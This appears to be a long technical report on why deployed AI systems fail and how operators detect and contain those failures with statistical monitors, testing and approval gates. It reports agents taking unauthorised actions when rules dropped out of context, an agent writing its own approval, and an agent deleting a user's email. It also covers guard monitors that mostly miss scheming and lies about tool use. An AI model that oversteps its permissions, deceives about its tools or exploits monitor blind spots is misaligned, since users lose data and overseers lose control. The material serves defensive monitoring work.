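| Claude on the wrong servers | Serving infrastructure | Abrupt | A growing number of complaints |
| Claude Code's reasoning | Harness | Abrupt, after an hour's idleness | Complaints of forgetfulness |
| OpenClaw inbox | Harness, by the user's account | Abrupt | Deletions the user happened to see |

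Both gradual failures came from the model, and all three abrupt ones came from the software around it. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, but there is reason to expect this pattern because a routing decision or a cleared block of reasoning changes what happens from one request to the next, while many small influences usually shape a model's response to a growing conversation. A failure that is abrupt for one user can also look gradual from outside. Each misrouted Claude request went wrong immediately, but complaints built up over weeks as the share of such requests rose.

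The evidence about causes is better for the two Anthropic cases than for the others. Engineers can trace a software fault to a specific code change, undo that change, and see whether the problem goes away, but there is no single change to undo when a model behaves badly in long conversations. Software faults therefore probably make up a larger share of explained failures than of all failures.

More capable models would help with only some of these problems. They might respond more calmly to a hostile user or recognise danger late in a conversation, but they can't recover reasoning that the harness has deleted or control which server receives a request.

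### What case reports leave out

Only one of the five cases includes a true rate, and it measures exposure rather than failure. Anthropic counted how many requests went to the wrong servers, but not how many of those requests received a bad answer. A failure rate requires both the number of failures and the number of comparable attempts. For OpenClaw, those would be how many other people lost email and how many had connected a large inbox with a similar instruction. Without those numbers, Yue's experience is compatible with a failure in half of such sessions or in one in 10,000.

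Reports also tend to attribute a failure to whichever cause is visible. Yue knew that her inbox was large, and Microsoft knew that many of the strange chats were long, but neither fact shows that a smaller inbox or a shorter chat would have prevented the failure. Logs help, but they must include the exact input that reached the model, because the user's view of the conversation may contain messages that the harness had already removed or summarised. With that input, an investigator could rerun the request, restore the missing instruction and see whether the deletions stop.

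Some failures go unreported. Bing's answers spread because they were lurid, and Yue's story spread partly because her job is to keep AI systems under control. Anthropic investigated after many people had complained, and its products have enough users for even a small fault to produce many complaints. A company that runs an internal assistant for 200 employees has too few users for that. If truncation drops a clause from a long contract and the assistant summarises the rest fluently, the person reading the summary may never find out.

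## Statistical detection of unfamiliar inputs and falling quality

Anthropic learned of both its faults from users' complaints, in one case weeks after the fault began. Software could in principle raise an alarm sooner, but it would have to both flag individual inputs that are unlike the training data, so that someone can check the answers before relying on them, and detect changes in a stream of inputs or answers, even when no single item looks odd. Monitoring answers might have caught the misrouted Claude requests, but flagging strange inputs would not have, because the requests were ordinary prompts that got worse answers.

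### Scores for a single input

A detector of unfamiliar inputs scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold. The simplest score is perplexity, which equals e^L for an input whose average loss per token is L. The factory shorthand described earlier should score high, because a model trained on ordinary text predicts it badly. But perplexity depends on the average loss, so a few strange tokens in a long input barely change it. If 10 tokens in 1,000 each have a loss 8 higher than usual, the average loss rises by 0.08 and perplexity rises by about 8%.

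The Mahalanobis distance uses the model's internal representation instead. The detector averages the lists of numbers that the model computes for each token, which gives one list z for the whole input. It then compares z with the mean μ and covariance Σ of the same averages for familiar inputs:

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

If the directions are uncorrelated, d² is the sum of the squared distances along each direction, measured in standard deviations. A difference of 3 units adds only 0.36 in a direction where familiar inputs have a standard deviation of 5, but 36 where the standard deviation is 0.5. In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) compared 10,000 harmless texts with 2,000 toxic ones. A randomly chosen toxic text scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 73% of the time with plain distance from the mean, and 94% of the time with Mahalanobis distance, which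 adjusts for spread in this way. Researchers call this percentage the AUROC, and guessing would give 50%.

Their own method uses nearest neighbours. Around each of m familiar texts, the software draws a ball just large enough to hold that text's k nearest familiar neighbours. The density score of a new text y is

density(y) = (number of balls that contain y) / (k × m).

A text from the same source as the familiar texts falls inside k balls on average, while one far from all of them falls inside none. Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, this density measure doesn't assume that familiar texts form a single cluster. Ganguly and colleagues combine density with three related measures, calculate all four with three embedding models, and learn their usual values from about 40,000 harmless prompts.

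At a threshold that caught 95% of the offensive messages in one collection, the detector wrongly flagged 2% of harmless prompts, compared with 75% for the best competing method. However, the harmless prompts came from collections of instructions for assistants and the offensive messages from a separate benchmark, so a detector could score well by separating instructions from another style of writing, without recognising harm.

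### Near and distant shifts

An operator may want to detect differences in source. In *AP-OOD*, Hofmann, Huber and colleagues (2026) took a model trained to summarise BBC articles and tested it on text from four other sources. The table gives the AUROC of scores calculated from the model's output.

| Score | CNN and Daily Mail | Newsroom (news) | Reddit posts | Chat dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
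| Perplexity | 42% | 53% | 83% | 78% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63% | 87% | 97% | 97% |
| Nearest neighbours | 74% | 87% | 96% | 97% |
| AP-OOD | 94% | 94% | 99% | 99% |

Most of the scores easily separate BBC articles from chats and Reddit posts, but are less reliable at separating them from other publishers' news articles. On CNN and Daily Mail articles, perplexity does worse than random guessing. Earlier researchers found that a BBC-trained summariser given CNN articles often produced the sentence "All images are copyrighted". A model can give every word in a stock sentence like this a high probability, which may explain why a useless summary gets a reassuring score.

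AP-OOD, the team's own method, learns how much weight to give each token instead of averaging them equally, which helps when different inputs have the same average. For example, suppose familiar inputs have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), and unfamiliar inputs have tokens near (−1, 1) and (1, −1). Both pairs average to (0, 0), so no score based on the average can distinguish them.

More fundamentally, a model's internal representation may not capture the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 54%, barely above chance, because the classifier's training hadn't required it to tell dogs from cats. They also found that, in larger image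 models, the features that best revealed one kind of unfamiliar picture made other kinds harder to detect. An operator who doesn't know how inputs will change therefore can't choose the right features in advance.

These results come from image classifiers with a fixed set of labels. A language model has to predict every kind of text in its training data, so it probably preserves more of the differences between inputs. But uncertainty is still an unreliable sign of unfamiliarity, because a language model can be uncertain about a familiar question that has several good answers and confident about a new one that it has misread.

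Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would miss some mistakes and flag some correct answers. GPT-6.2 Astra handled most of the new games in ARC-AGI-3 well, while leading models still miscount familiar objects such as coffee mugs. In the earlier study of real users' prompts, the size of a shift was also a poor guide to the loss it caused.

### Safety classifiers and new kinds of failure

Combining an unfamiliarity score with a direct test for bad behaviour could reduce this problem. Many operators already run a guard model, a second model that classifies conversations as safe or unsafe. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (Feng, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tests how guard models handle kinds of unsafe behaviour that their training left out.

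Existing guard models have been trained on so many kinds of unsafe conversation that it is hard to find a kind they haven't seen. The team therefore trained its own guards on a restricted set of about 85,000 labelled conversations and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from that set. Some involved unusual user prompts, such as jailbreaks, which are designed to get around a model's safety training, while others involved an ordinary prompt and a strange answer.

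They combined the two signals by adding a multiple of the unfamiliarity score to the guard's score. They used the largest multiple that didn't reduce detection of familiar unsafe conversations, and set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations. The table shows the share of unsafe conversations caught by monitors based on Google's Gemma 2 9B.

| Kind of failure | Guard alone | With Mahalanobis | With Mahalanobis and perplexity |
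|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar from training | 90.8% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hiding the use of tools | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Extreme flattery or agreement | 49.9% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% | 87.8% | 89.7% |

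The study reports that average recall, the share of unsafe conversations caught, rose from 38.8% to 45.7%, but those averages include the familiar failures in the first row. Over the seven new kinds alone, recall rose from 31% to 39%, so even the best combination missed about three in five of those conversations. Both kinds of deception about tools went almost undetected, as did insecure code. Feng and colleagues explain that a lie about a tool may involve only a few odd tokens, which barely affect an average over the conversation.

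The gain is still useful compared with the gain from a larger guard. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the best combination based on a 1.5-billion-parameter model matched or beat a 32-billion-parameter guard alone. Running five guards together didn't help, because they tended to make the same mistakes. More varied training data helped with hidden tool use and scheming, but for most other failures the gain was about as large as expected from similarities between the test sets.

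The main drawback is false alarms on harmless but unfamiliar conversations, because the 1% false-alarm rate holds only for traffic like the training data. When the team translated safe conversations into Swahili, the guard alone flagged none of them. Adding the Mahalanobis distance raised the false-alarm rate to 98.4%, while adding perplexity instead raised it to 10.9%. Including just 20 Swahili conversations in the Mahalanobis detector's reference data lowered its rate to 7.6% with no loss of recall. This fix is easy once somebody has noticed the problem, but a real service gets many kinds of new, harmless input.

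Perplexity seems to offer the better tradeoff here. On its own, it raised recall on the new failures to 36%, most of the available gain, and produced about a ninth as many false alarms in Swahili.

### How many flags are right

Even a low false-alarm rate produces many false flags when faults are rare. Suppose a service handles a million requests and 0.8% of the answers are faulty, the same as the share of requests that Anthropic misrouted at first. A detector that has 90% recall and wrongly flags 1% of good answers would catch 7,200 faulty answers but also flag 9,920 good ones.

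| | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty answers | 8,000 | 7,200 |
| Good answers | 992,000 | 9,920 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 17,120 |

Only 42% of the flags are right. In general, if a share π of answers is faulty, r is the recall and f is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

At 39% recall, which the best monitor above achieved on new failures, 24% of flags would be correct. If faults were ten times rarer, less than 7% of flags from a detector with 90% recall would be correct. Lowering the false-alarm rate usually helps more than raising recall. At a rate of 0.1%, 88% of the flags in the example would be correct.

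A person reviewing those 17,120 flags would waste more than half the effort, but the number of flags is still informative. The detector would flag about 171 of every 10,000 answers with the fault, compared with about 100, give or take 10, without it. If the false-alarm rate was steady, an operator could be nearly certain that something had changed without knowing which answers were bad.

### Adding up small changes

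A monitor for a stream reduces each item, or each batch of items, to a number and raises an alarm the first time some running statistic passes a limit. As Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, puts it, the question changes from whether an answer is good to whether the system's behaviour has changed. The classic rule is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, from a 1954 paper by E. S. Page:

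S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + x_t − μ₀ − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

Here x_t is the latest measurement and μ₀ is its normal average. The allowance k makes the sum drift down when nothing is wrong, and the maximum stops it from falling below zero, so a long normal period doesn't hide a later fault.

In the example above, a normal batch of 1,000 answers has about 10 flags. Suppose that k is 3.5, h is 12, and six batches have 12, 9, 16, 19, 15 and 18 flags. The sum after each batch is then 0, 0, 2.5, 8, 9.5 and 14, and the alarm comes at the sixth batch. A service with many batches a day would sometimes get 19 flags in one batch by chance, so no single count here is conclusive, but the sum is convincing because the high counts come together.

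After a lasting rise of Δ, the sum grows by Δ − k per step on average, so the delay is roughly h/(Δ − k). Doubling h roughly doubles the delay, but the average time to a false alarm grows at least exponentially in h under the conditions of a theorem in *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (2026). The rule can therefore be both quick and reliable when the operator knows the normal behaviour well. In the same study, false alarms came sooner than intended when the calibration period was short and the scores had occasional extreme values.

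The threshold h is hard to choose from the formula alone. *KAISEN* (2026) tried several thresholds in 48 runs of a monitor for clinical risk models. At one threshold, all 27 false alarms came from five runs that shared a random seed, while most of the missed changes came from runs with a different seed. *KAISEN* advises setting a target false-alarm rate in advance, using data from the population the system will serve, and recommends no default threshold. It also warns that a strict threshold can make the average detection delay misleadingly short, because runs that never raise an alarm are left out of it.

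The same rule can operate within a single answer. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applied it token by token and detected invented content about 12 tokens after it began. At that setting, false alarms came every 100 tokens on average. A correct 500-token answer would set off about five, far too many to interrupt the user for each one.

### Shifts in a safety classifier's scores

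CUSUM works best when the operator knows which average will move. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, mainly tested a monitor that responds to any change in the distribution of a classifier's scores. It uses the Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic,

D = max_x |F_recent(x) − F_ref(x)|,

where F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. The statistic is the largest gap between the recent scores and a fixed reference sample.

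Each of the 800 test streams had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 from a different source, most of them harmful. The monitor raised an alarm in every stream, but in 106 cases it also raised one before the change or in a matching stream with no change. This leaves 694 valid detections (86.8%). With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was 39.7 prompts. The false-alarm rate on unchanged streams ranged from 2% to 9.5%, depending on the classifier.

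Replacing every harmless prompt at once is an easy change to detect. Leong also simulated streams in which only some prompts came from the new source.

| Monitor | Smallest share detected in at least 80% of streams | Delay at that share | Delay at a 12% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| KS | 20% | 365 prompts | 1,421 prompts |
| CUSUM | 4% | 931 prompts | 88 prompts |

At the 12% share, KS also missed 45% of the streams. KS compares only the most recent scores with the reference, so a small change can look like noise in each window, while CUSUM keeps adding up the evidence. The lowest share in the test was 4%, five times the 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests that Anthropic first misrouted. A large service could detect smaller shares because it has far more requests, but it would need a score that the fault changed.

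When harmless prompts came from five sources, including code and creative writing, the KS monitor's false alarms rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Recalibrating on this mixed traffic brought them down to 2.6%. CUSUM raised an alarm in essentially every harmless stream in one run of this experiment, but in another its false alarms showed almost no increase. Leong could not reconcile the two results and doesn't claim that CUSUM copes with mixed traffic, so its advantage in the simulation may not hold in a real service.

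### Betting on a change

All these monitors require someone to choose what to measure. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the monitor learn this as the stream arrives. At each step, it uses past items to fit a function that scores how much an item looks like it came after a change. It then places an imaginary bet on the next item. The return r_t is that item's score minus the average score in a calibration set, and the wealth is

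M_t = (1 + M_{t−1})(1 + λr_t), starting from M_0 = 0.

λ sets the size of the bet, and the 1 is a new unit of money added at each step. If nothing has changed, the bet is fair, so wealth grows by at most about one unit per step on average. A false alarm at 1/α therefore takes at least 1/α steps on average, or 100 steps if α is 0.01. After a change, with λ = 0.5 and a steady return of 0.4, wealth starting from zero passes 100 in 16 steps.

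The guarantee becomes exact only as the calibration set grows, but 30 items were usually enough in simulations. The monitor can change its guess at every step without weakening the guarantee because it must place each bet before it receives the next item.

The most realistic test used notes from a hospital's rheumatology department, where an AI system drafts notes for doctors to correct. The supplier updated the model in February 2026, and the monitors compared the notes and corrections from the 60 days before and after. Monitors that learned what to measure detected the update sooner than those with a fixed measure. One version used a language model to propose yes-or-no questions about the notes, and these questions also helped explain the change. In one run, the share of drafts with unnecessary material, such as introductory sentences, fell from 93% to 60%.

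The change in the notes was an improvement, and doctors reported that the new notes were better organised. The alarm correctly detected the change, but an operator who treated every alarm as a loss of quality would have investigated the wrong thing.

Leong also tried a betting test, which initially detected weak changes better than the KS monitor. The advantage disappeared once the KS monitor had an equally large reference sample. KS was then faster in 8 of 12 combinations of classifier and change, with an average delay of 27.5 prompts compared with 35.7 for the betting test. This is consistent with the hospital result because Leong's betting test followed one fixed score, whereas Zhou and colleagues gained speed by learning which features to follow.

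### Adjusting a classifier after an alarm

Once a monitor has raised an alarm, conformal prediction can make the system more cautious. For a safety classifier with two labels, the method starts with labelled examples and gives each the score 1 − p, where p is the probability the classifier gave to the correct label. It then finds a value q that about 90% of these scores don't exceed. For a new input, the system keeps every label whose score is at most q, and declines to decide if it keeps both labels or neither. The kept labels include the right one at least 90% of the time, on average, if new inputs are exchangeable with the old examples, meaning that any ordering of them is equally likely.

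Xie points out that deployed language models seldom meet this condition, because users react to earlier answers and the software around the model changes. When Leong switched a stream to paraphrased harmful prompts, the labels kept for Meta's Llama Guard 3 included the right one about 18% of the time, down from 89%. The labelled examples were all harmless and the new prompts were all harmful, so most services will face a milder change.

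The standard remedy gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new inputs. In three of the four classifiers, the share of correct sets then recovered by at most 10 percentage points. The software that estimated the weights could separate old inputs from new ones perfectly, so it gave every old example the same minimum weight, and it showed no error message. Reducing the internal representations to 32 numbers made the estimate work again for Llama Guard on a set of real jailbreaks, where the share of correct sets rose from 55.5% to 88.5%.

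### Checking a few answers

The most direct way to detect falling quality is to check answers, but people can check only a small share of them. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few true labels with many labels from another model. In its basic form, the estimated error rate is

R = (1/N) Σ ẽ_j + (1/n) Σ (e_i − ẽ_i).

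The first sum covers N answers that only the labelling model has marked, where ẽ_j is 1 if it marked answer j as wrong. The second sum covers n answers with true labels and corrects the labelling model's bias. If that model misses errors in 5% of answers, the correction adds those 5 percentage points back on average. The estimate is therefore unbiased even if the labelling model is poor, but a poor model makes the estimate noisier.

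The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong enough evidence that the average error rate since the start has risen by more than a set tolerance. The chance of a false alarm at any point in the run has a fixed limit. In a test with a small Qwen model answering questions, the team introduced harder questions at step 200, and the rise in the average error rate passed the tolerance at step 280. With one true label and 15 model labels per step, the alarm came at about step 500, compared with 530 for true labels alone. Better labelling models shortened the wait. An adaptive version of the method raised the alarm at step 509 with a 3-billion-parameter labelling model and at step 450 with GPT-4.1.

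A saving of 30 steps is modest, and even with the extra labels the alarm came 220 steps after the error rate passed the limit. Averaging from the start adds further delay in a long-running service. If the error rate is 10% for 10,000 steps and then jumps to 30%, the average takes another 3,333 steps to pass 15%, even with perfect measurement. CUSUM largely avoids this delay because its sum stays near zero during good periods, and its allowance k lets it tolerate small rises. The newer method, however, sets a fixed limit on the chance of ever raising a false alarm. It also responds to actual errors, which none of the unfamiliarity scores do.

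### Scores that change with length

Long inputs create a problem because many scores depend on length even when quality doesn't. Perplexity often falls as a model gets more context. An average of token representations varies less over more tokens. If the tokens were independent, averages over 100 tokens would have ten times the spread of averages over 10,000. A threshold set on short messages would then be too loose for long documents, and one set on long documents would flag many ordinary short messages. Separate thresholds for different lengths would help, but only if the operator has enough good examples of each length.

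A score can also stay steady while the model fails. The ALiBi model described earlier lost its ability to retrieve a number from a long text, but its perplexity did not rise.

The monitoring software may truncate the input. In one of Leong's tests, harmful passages sat inside long, harmless documents, but the test software passed only the first 1,000 characters to the classifiers. This cut out the harmful passage entirely in 200 of 300 examples. The monitor still detected a change because the harmless text was unusual, so the detection rate alone would not have revealed the truncation.

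Output limits can cause similar failures. Leong found that three reasoning models used as monitors, including OpenAI's o3, returned no valid scores in 100 attempts when limited to 16 tokens, because they used up the limit before answering. Software that treats an empty reply as a default score will then report that everything is normal.

Gradual decline within a conversation is even harder to detect. According to *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026), the decline begins at the first turn, so the early turns normally used as the baseline are already affected. In one set of tests, the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes at a 5% false-alarm rate.

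They also developed rules on GPT-4o mini and applied them unchanged to two other models.

| Model | CUSUM, declining conversations caught | Fixed threshold, declining conversations caught | Fixed threshold, false alarms in stable conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 6 of 18 | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1 of 18 | 16 of 18 | 3 of 12 |

The two rules used different measures of the conversation, so this isn't a clean comparison of CUSUM with a threshold, but neither rule would be reliable enough to use alone. The monitor needed 40 turns before it could raise an alarm, but the first planned change came at turn 34. A baseline from separate, short conversations would remove this wait, though the operator would then have to distinguish a decline from the normal differences between short and long conversations.

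## How operators test for, monitor and contain these failures

Statistical detection is slow and misses many failures, so operators rely mostly on ordinary engineering. They count tokens, test each release, monitor live traffic and limit what an agent can do when it goes wrong. Experiments support only a few of these measures. For several others, the best evidence is a company's account of its own faults, and the rest are supported only by argument.

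### Token accounting

An operator can prevent most overflow by working out in advance how much of the context window (say, 200,000 tokens for a coding agent) the history may take.

| Use | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Instructions and tool definitions | 25,000 |
| Reserve for output and reasoning | 40,000 |
| Largest possible tool result | 30,000 |
| Left for history | 105,000 |

The harness must condense the history by the time it reaches 105,000 tokens, when the whole input is 130,000 tokens, or 65% of the window. Inspect's default threshold of 90% would be too late, because an input just under it would leave only about 20,000 tokens for output, half the planned reserve.

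The limit also depends on when the harness checks. The allowance of 30,000 tokens covers one tool result that arrives after the last check. Pi normally checks only when a turn ends, and a turn can include several tool calls. Two results of the maximum size would lower the safe limit to 75,000 tokens.

Operators also have to count text they don't send themselves. In the post *Responses API*, a developer describes sending short messages and a system prompt of 7,000 characters, or about 1,750 tokens, yet often exceeding the context window. The developer suspected the earlier conversation history or the file-search results, which OpenAI's servers load.

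A model may accept less input than its advertised context window suggests. According to a reply in the OpenAI forum thread *How do the models handle input sizes over the context window length?*, GPT-5 models accept at most 272,000 tokens of input, out of a 400,000-token window. A cap like this may explain why Wang and colleagues couldn't test GPT-5.4-mini at 320,000 tokens, 80% of its window. The API returned errors every time, so they used 220,000 instead.

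Operators can do the arithmetic on the context limit without an experiment, but they need one to choose how far below the limit to start compacting. In Salle and colleagues' long runs, compacting sooner hardly changed the newer models' scores. Wang and colleagues found that more constraints were kept when histories were shorter, but they didn't test whether this makes up for the extra compactions that a low threshold causes.

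Those extra compactions are the main drawback. If each one leaves 25,000 tokens of summary and recent messages, the agent above has room for 80,000 more before the next, or about five rounds at 15,000 tokens each. Earendil explains that each compaction also makes the next request more expensive, because the provider has to reprocess everything after the first changed token. Anthropic suggests that an operator's own code can compact at natural breaks, such as after every few support tickets. That should leave less unfinished work to summarise, though Anthropic gives no measurements.

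### Measuring effective length for each release

Published long-context scores are weak evidence of how a model will perform on an operator's own task. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports that one model still retrieved four hidden items perfectly at 28,000 tokens and scored at least 90% when it had to combine evidence. On a task that required tracking a value through six steps, its score fell to about 30% by 16,000 tokens. The resulting advice is to test the hardest operation the work requires and to set a separate standard for each task.

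In a practical test, the operator takes questions from real work with known answers and asks them at several input lengths, padding them with the kind of material the system normally receives. If the model passes at 50,000 tokens and fails at 75,000, its effective length is somewhere between the two. Small tests can mislead because a weak model may pass by chance. With 30 questions and a pass mark of 90%, a model whose true accuracy is 80% would pass 12% of the time.

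Asking the same questions at each length makes the comparison more precise. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, recommends comparing outcomes item by item for this reason. Suppose a model answers 92 of 100 questions correctly at one length and 82 at another, with 12 questions right only at the shorter length and two right only at the longer. The standard error of the 10-point drop is 3.6 points in the matched comparison, but would be 4.7 points with different questions at each length.

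The tester should also choose lengths just below and just above every limit in the software, such as the compaction threshold, the input cap and any length at which the service changes servers. A test at 74,000 and 76,000 tokens could catch the early cuts reported in *Ultra Aggressive Truncation Behavior* if the tester put a code word in the first message and asked for it in the last. If the model fails only at the longer length and the service reports fewer input tokens than the harness sent, truncation is almost certainly the cause.

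The operator has to repeat the test whenever the model, the harness or the standing instructions change. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) advises using a fixed model version where the provider offers one and rerunning tests after even a minor update. This is advice rather than an experimental result. A fixed version gives only partial protection because servers can also cause failures, as they did with the misrouted Claude requests.

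This test is small compared with the full experiment described earlier. Asking fifty questions three times each at input lengths of 10,000, 50,000, 74,000, 76,000, 104,000 and 106,000 tokens takes 900 requests and 63 million input tokens. Writing good questions and checking the answers probably takes more effort than running the test.

### Test questions on live servers

A test before release can't detect a server that somebody misconfigures a month later. To catch this, an operator can keep sending questions with known answers through the same route as customers' requests.

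It may take many such probes to find a fault that affects few requests. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong servers, it takes about 373 independent probes to have a 95% chance that at least one reaches them. At 16%, it takes 18. If routing is sticky, each probe also has to start a new session.

Customers who buy access to a model can monitor it in a similar way. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) request a single output token and record the log probability the model gives each candidate token. These values vary slightly even when the model has not changed, so the test compares averages. It detected changes as small as one step of further training, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

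This is good experimental evidence that cheap monitoring can detect a change in the model. It doesn't show whether the answers got worse, so an operator still needs graded answers to tell a harmful change from a harmless one. Not every provider returns these probabilities, either. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) treats the problem as a statistical test in which the customer weighs false alarms and missed changes against cost. The possible changes it lists include further training, lower numerical precision and a new system prompt, and a user would notice only some of them.

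### Why averages miss small faults

Suppose that 10% of answers normally fail, and a fault raises the failure rate to 30% in one slice of traffic. An operator grades a random sample of all answers and compares the failure rate with the normal one, which is already well known. The test allows a 5% chance of a false alarm and should have an 80% chance of detecting the fault. The number of graded answers it needs is roughly

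n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / δ²,

where p is the normal failure rate and δ is the rise in the overall average.

| Share of traffic affected | Overall failure rate | Graded answers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8% | 10.16% | About 276,000 |
| 4% | 10.8% | About 11,000 |
| 16% | 13.2% | About 700 |

The 0.8% and 16% rows match the initial and highest misrouting rates for Claude Sonnet 4, though the failure rates are invented. Because δ is squared, a fault that affects a twentieth as much traffic takes 400 times as many answers to detect. Grading 276,000 answers at two minutes each would take 9,200 hours.

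Comparing answers from different groups of servers requires far less grading. If the operator knows which servers handled each request, grading about 60 answers from the faulty servers and 60 from the others gives the same chance of detection. The operator must wait for about 7,500 requests before 60 reach the faulty servers, but grades only 120 answers.

An operator who doesn't know where the fault is has to check many slices, and some will look bad by chance. With 200 slices and a 5% false-alarm rate, about ten would raise an alarm even if nothing was wrong. A threshold strict enough to keep the overall risk of a false alarm near 5% requires about 150 answers per slice, or 30,000 in total, which is still only about a ninth of 276,000.

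Slicing traffic works only if the logs record the property that defines the slice. Useful properties to log include the server group, the software version, the length of the input, the number of compactions so far and how long the session had been idle. Anthropic reports that its three faults of 2026 each affected a different slice of traffic on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. This account fits the case for slicing well, though that case rests mostly on arithmetic.

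### Staged rollouts

In a staged rollout, the operator gives a change to a small, known group of users and compares their results with everyone else's before expanding it. If the change raises the failure rate in that group by 20 percentage points, about 60 graded answers from each group should be enough to detect the increase. Detecting a two-point increase takes about 3,800 from each group.

A staged rollout can also end too soon to reveal a fault. A trial of short, busy sessions, for example, would have missed the fault that discarded Claude Code's reasoning. Changes that seem routine, such as the traffic adjustment that worsened the Claude misrouting, need a staged rollout too.

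OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that restricted internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed unwanted behaviour that the company's existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from what had happened and then restored limited access. This is one company's account without a comparison group, but it shows that a small, monitored deployment can reveal problems that tests have missed. This approach slows release, and the first users still bear some risk.

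### What Anthropic changed after its faults

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems to catch errors like the misrouting. It had also developed more sensitive evaluations and added pre-deployment tests for unexpected characters. It promised better tools for investigating complaints without weakening users' privacy.

The faults of 2026 led to a longer list, mostly about Claude Code:

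- More employees will use the same version as the public.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of tests for each model, and staff will keep testing the effect of removing individual lines.
- Changes that might make the model less capable will get a trial period, more tests and a gradual rollout.
- The company's automated code reviewer will be able to read more of the related code.

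Anthropic's account gives some support for testing individual lines. The instruction to keep answers short had passed several weeks of internal tests. Staff found the 3% drop only when they removed lines from the prompt and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed it. The only evidence for giving the reviewer more code is the case of Claude Opus 4.7 and the reasoning bug.

Having employees use the public version would probably not have been enough on its own, because the display change described earlier hid that bug in public builds too.

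The continuous evaluations announced in 2025 didn't prevent the faults of 2026. Those faults were in the products built around the model and didn't affect Anthropic's API, so even perfect monitoring of the API would have missed them. Anthropic has not published figures on how many faults the new measures have caught or how much sooner they were caught.

### Explicit errors

Containment measures limit the damage when testing and monitoring miss a fault. The simplest is to make the system stop with an error when the input is too long, since an error is easier to notice than missing text. Together AI, which hosts models for developers, describes rejecting the input as the easiest response to debug, because the developer knows immediately that there is a problem.

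The error should contain enough detail for the harness to act on it. Modular's *PromptTooLongError*, part of the documentation for its model-serving software, describes an error that includes both the number of tokens and the limit. One use it suggests is to truncate the prompt and retry. That would again lose text silently unless the harness also told the user what it had removed.

Explicit errors interrupt work. A user may prefer a slightly incomplete answer about a recipe to no answer at all, but an agent with permission to delete files should stop. Partial answers should be handled the same way, so a harness for current Claude models has to check for the code that Anthropic returns with them.

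### Rules outside the summary

Keeping rules out of the compacted history has the strongest experimental support of any containment measure. The constraint extractor and the restored rules described earlier both worked well in tests. Chen also put the same rule in different places before compacting. Compaction didn't raise violations when the rule was in a system message that the harness left intact, but it raised them by 50 points when the rule was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a stored memory and 33 when it came from a tool. In a further test, the harness kept the relevant rule alongside 15 others, and models never broke it.

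An operator can put its own permanent rules in the system message, but rules that users state during a session need separate storage, and the harness has to add them back after each compaction. With Anthropic's compaction, a developer can supply a different summary prompt, but it replaces the default, so a prompt that covered only the user's rules would lose the default's instructions to include progress and next steps. OpenAI returns its compacted history in encrypted form, so an operator can't read it to check which rules it contains.

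*The Missing Boundary* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment on when a missing rule matters. Five models received legitimate tasks, such as tidying a mailbox or managing a software release. The experiment varied whether the context still contained the rules and whether an unauthorised action was available. The agent could always finish the task by permitted means. The table shows how often it took an unauthorised action, with 300 runs in each cell.

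| | Rules in context | Rules missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised action unavailable | 0% | 0% |
| Unauthorised action available | 9% | 55% |

In four other kinds of task, agents broke no rules when they had the full history or a summary that kept the rules. When the summary left the rules out, they broke them in 87% of runs. The difference is convincing, but 87% is not an estimate for ordinary use, because the researchers wrote the summaries to omit the rules and chose tasks that had already produced many violations.

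Storing rules takes few tokens. Keeping the list correct takes more work, because the harness has to detect new rules, remove withdrawn ones and handle conflicts between rules.

### Approvals enforced in code

In 28 of 300 runs (the 9% in the table), an agent took a forbidden action while the rule was still in its context, which is a reason not to rely on stored rules alone. The zeros in the row above are true almost by definition, because an agent can't take an action that doesn't exist, but that is also the reason to enforce approvals in code.

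For example, a delete tool can refuse any call that lacks a valid approval, and only a button in the user's interface can create one. The files will remain even if the agent fails to request permission or writes its own approval, as one did in the inbox test. Jarmak distinguishes this kind of gate from an advisory review, which can record a rejection without preventing the action. Operators can test the gate by rejecting an action and checking that it doesn't happen.

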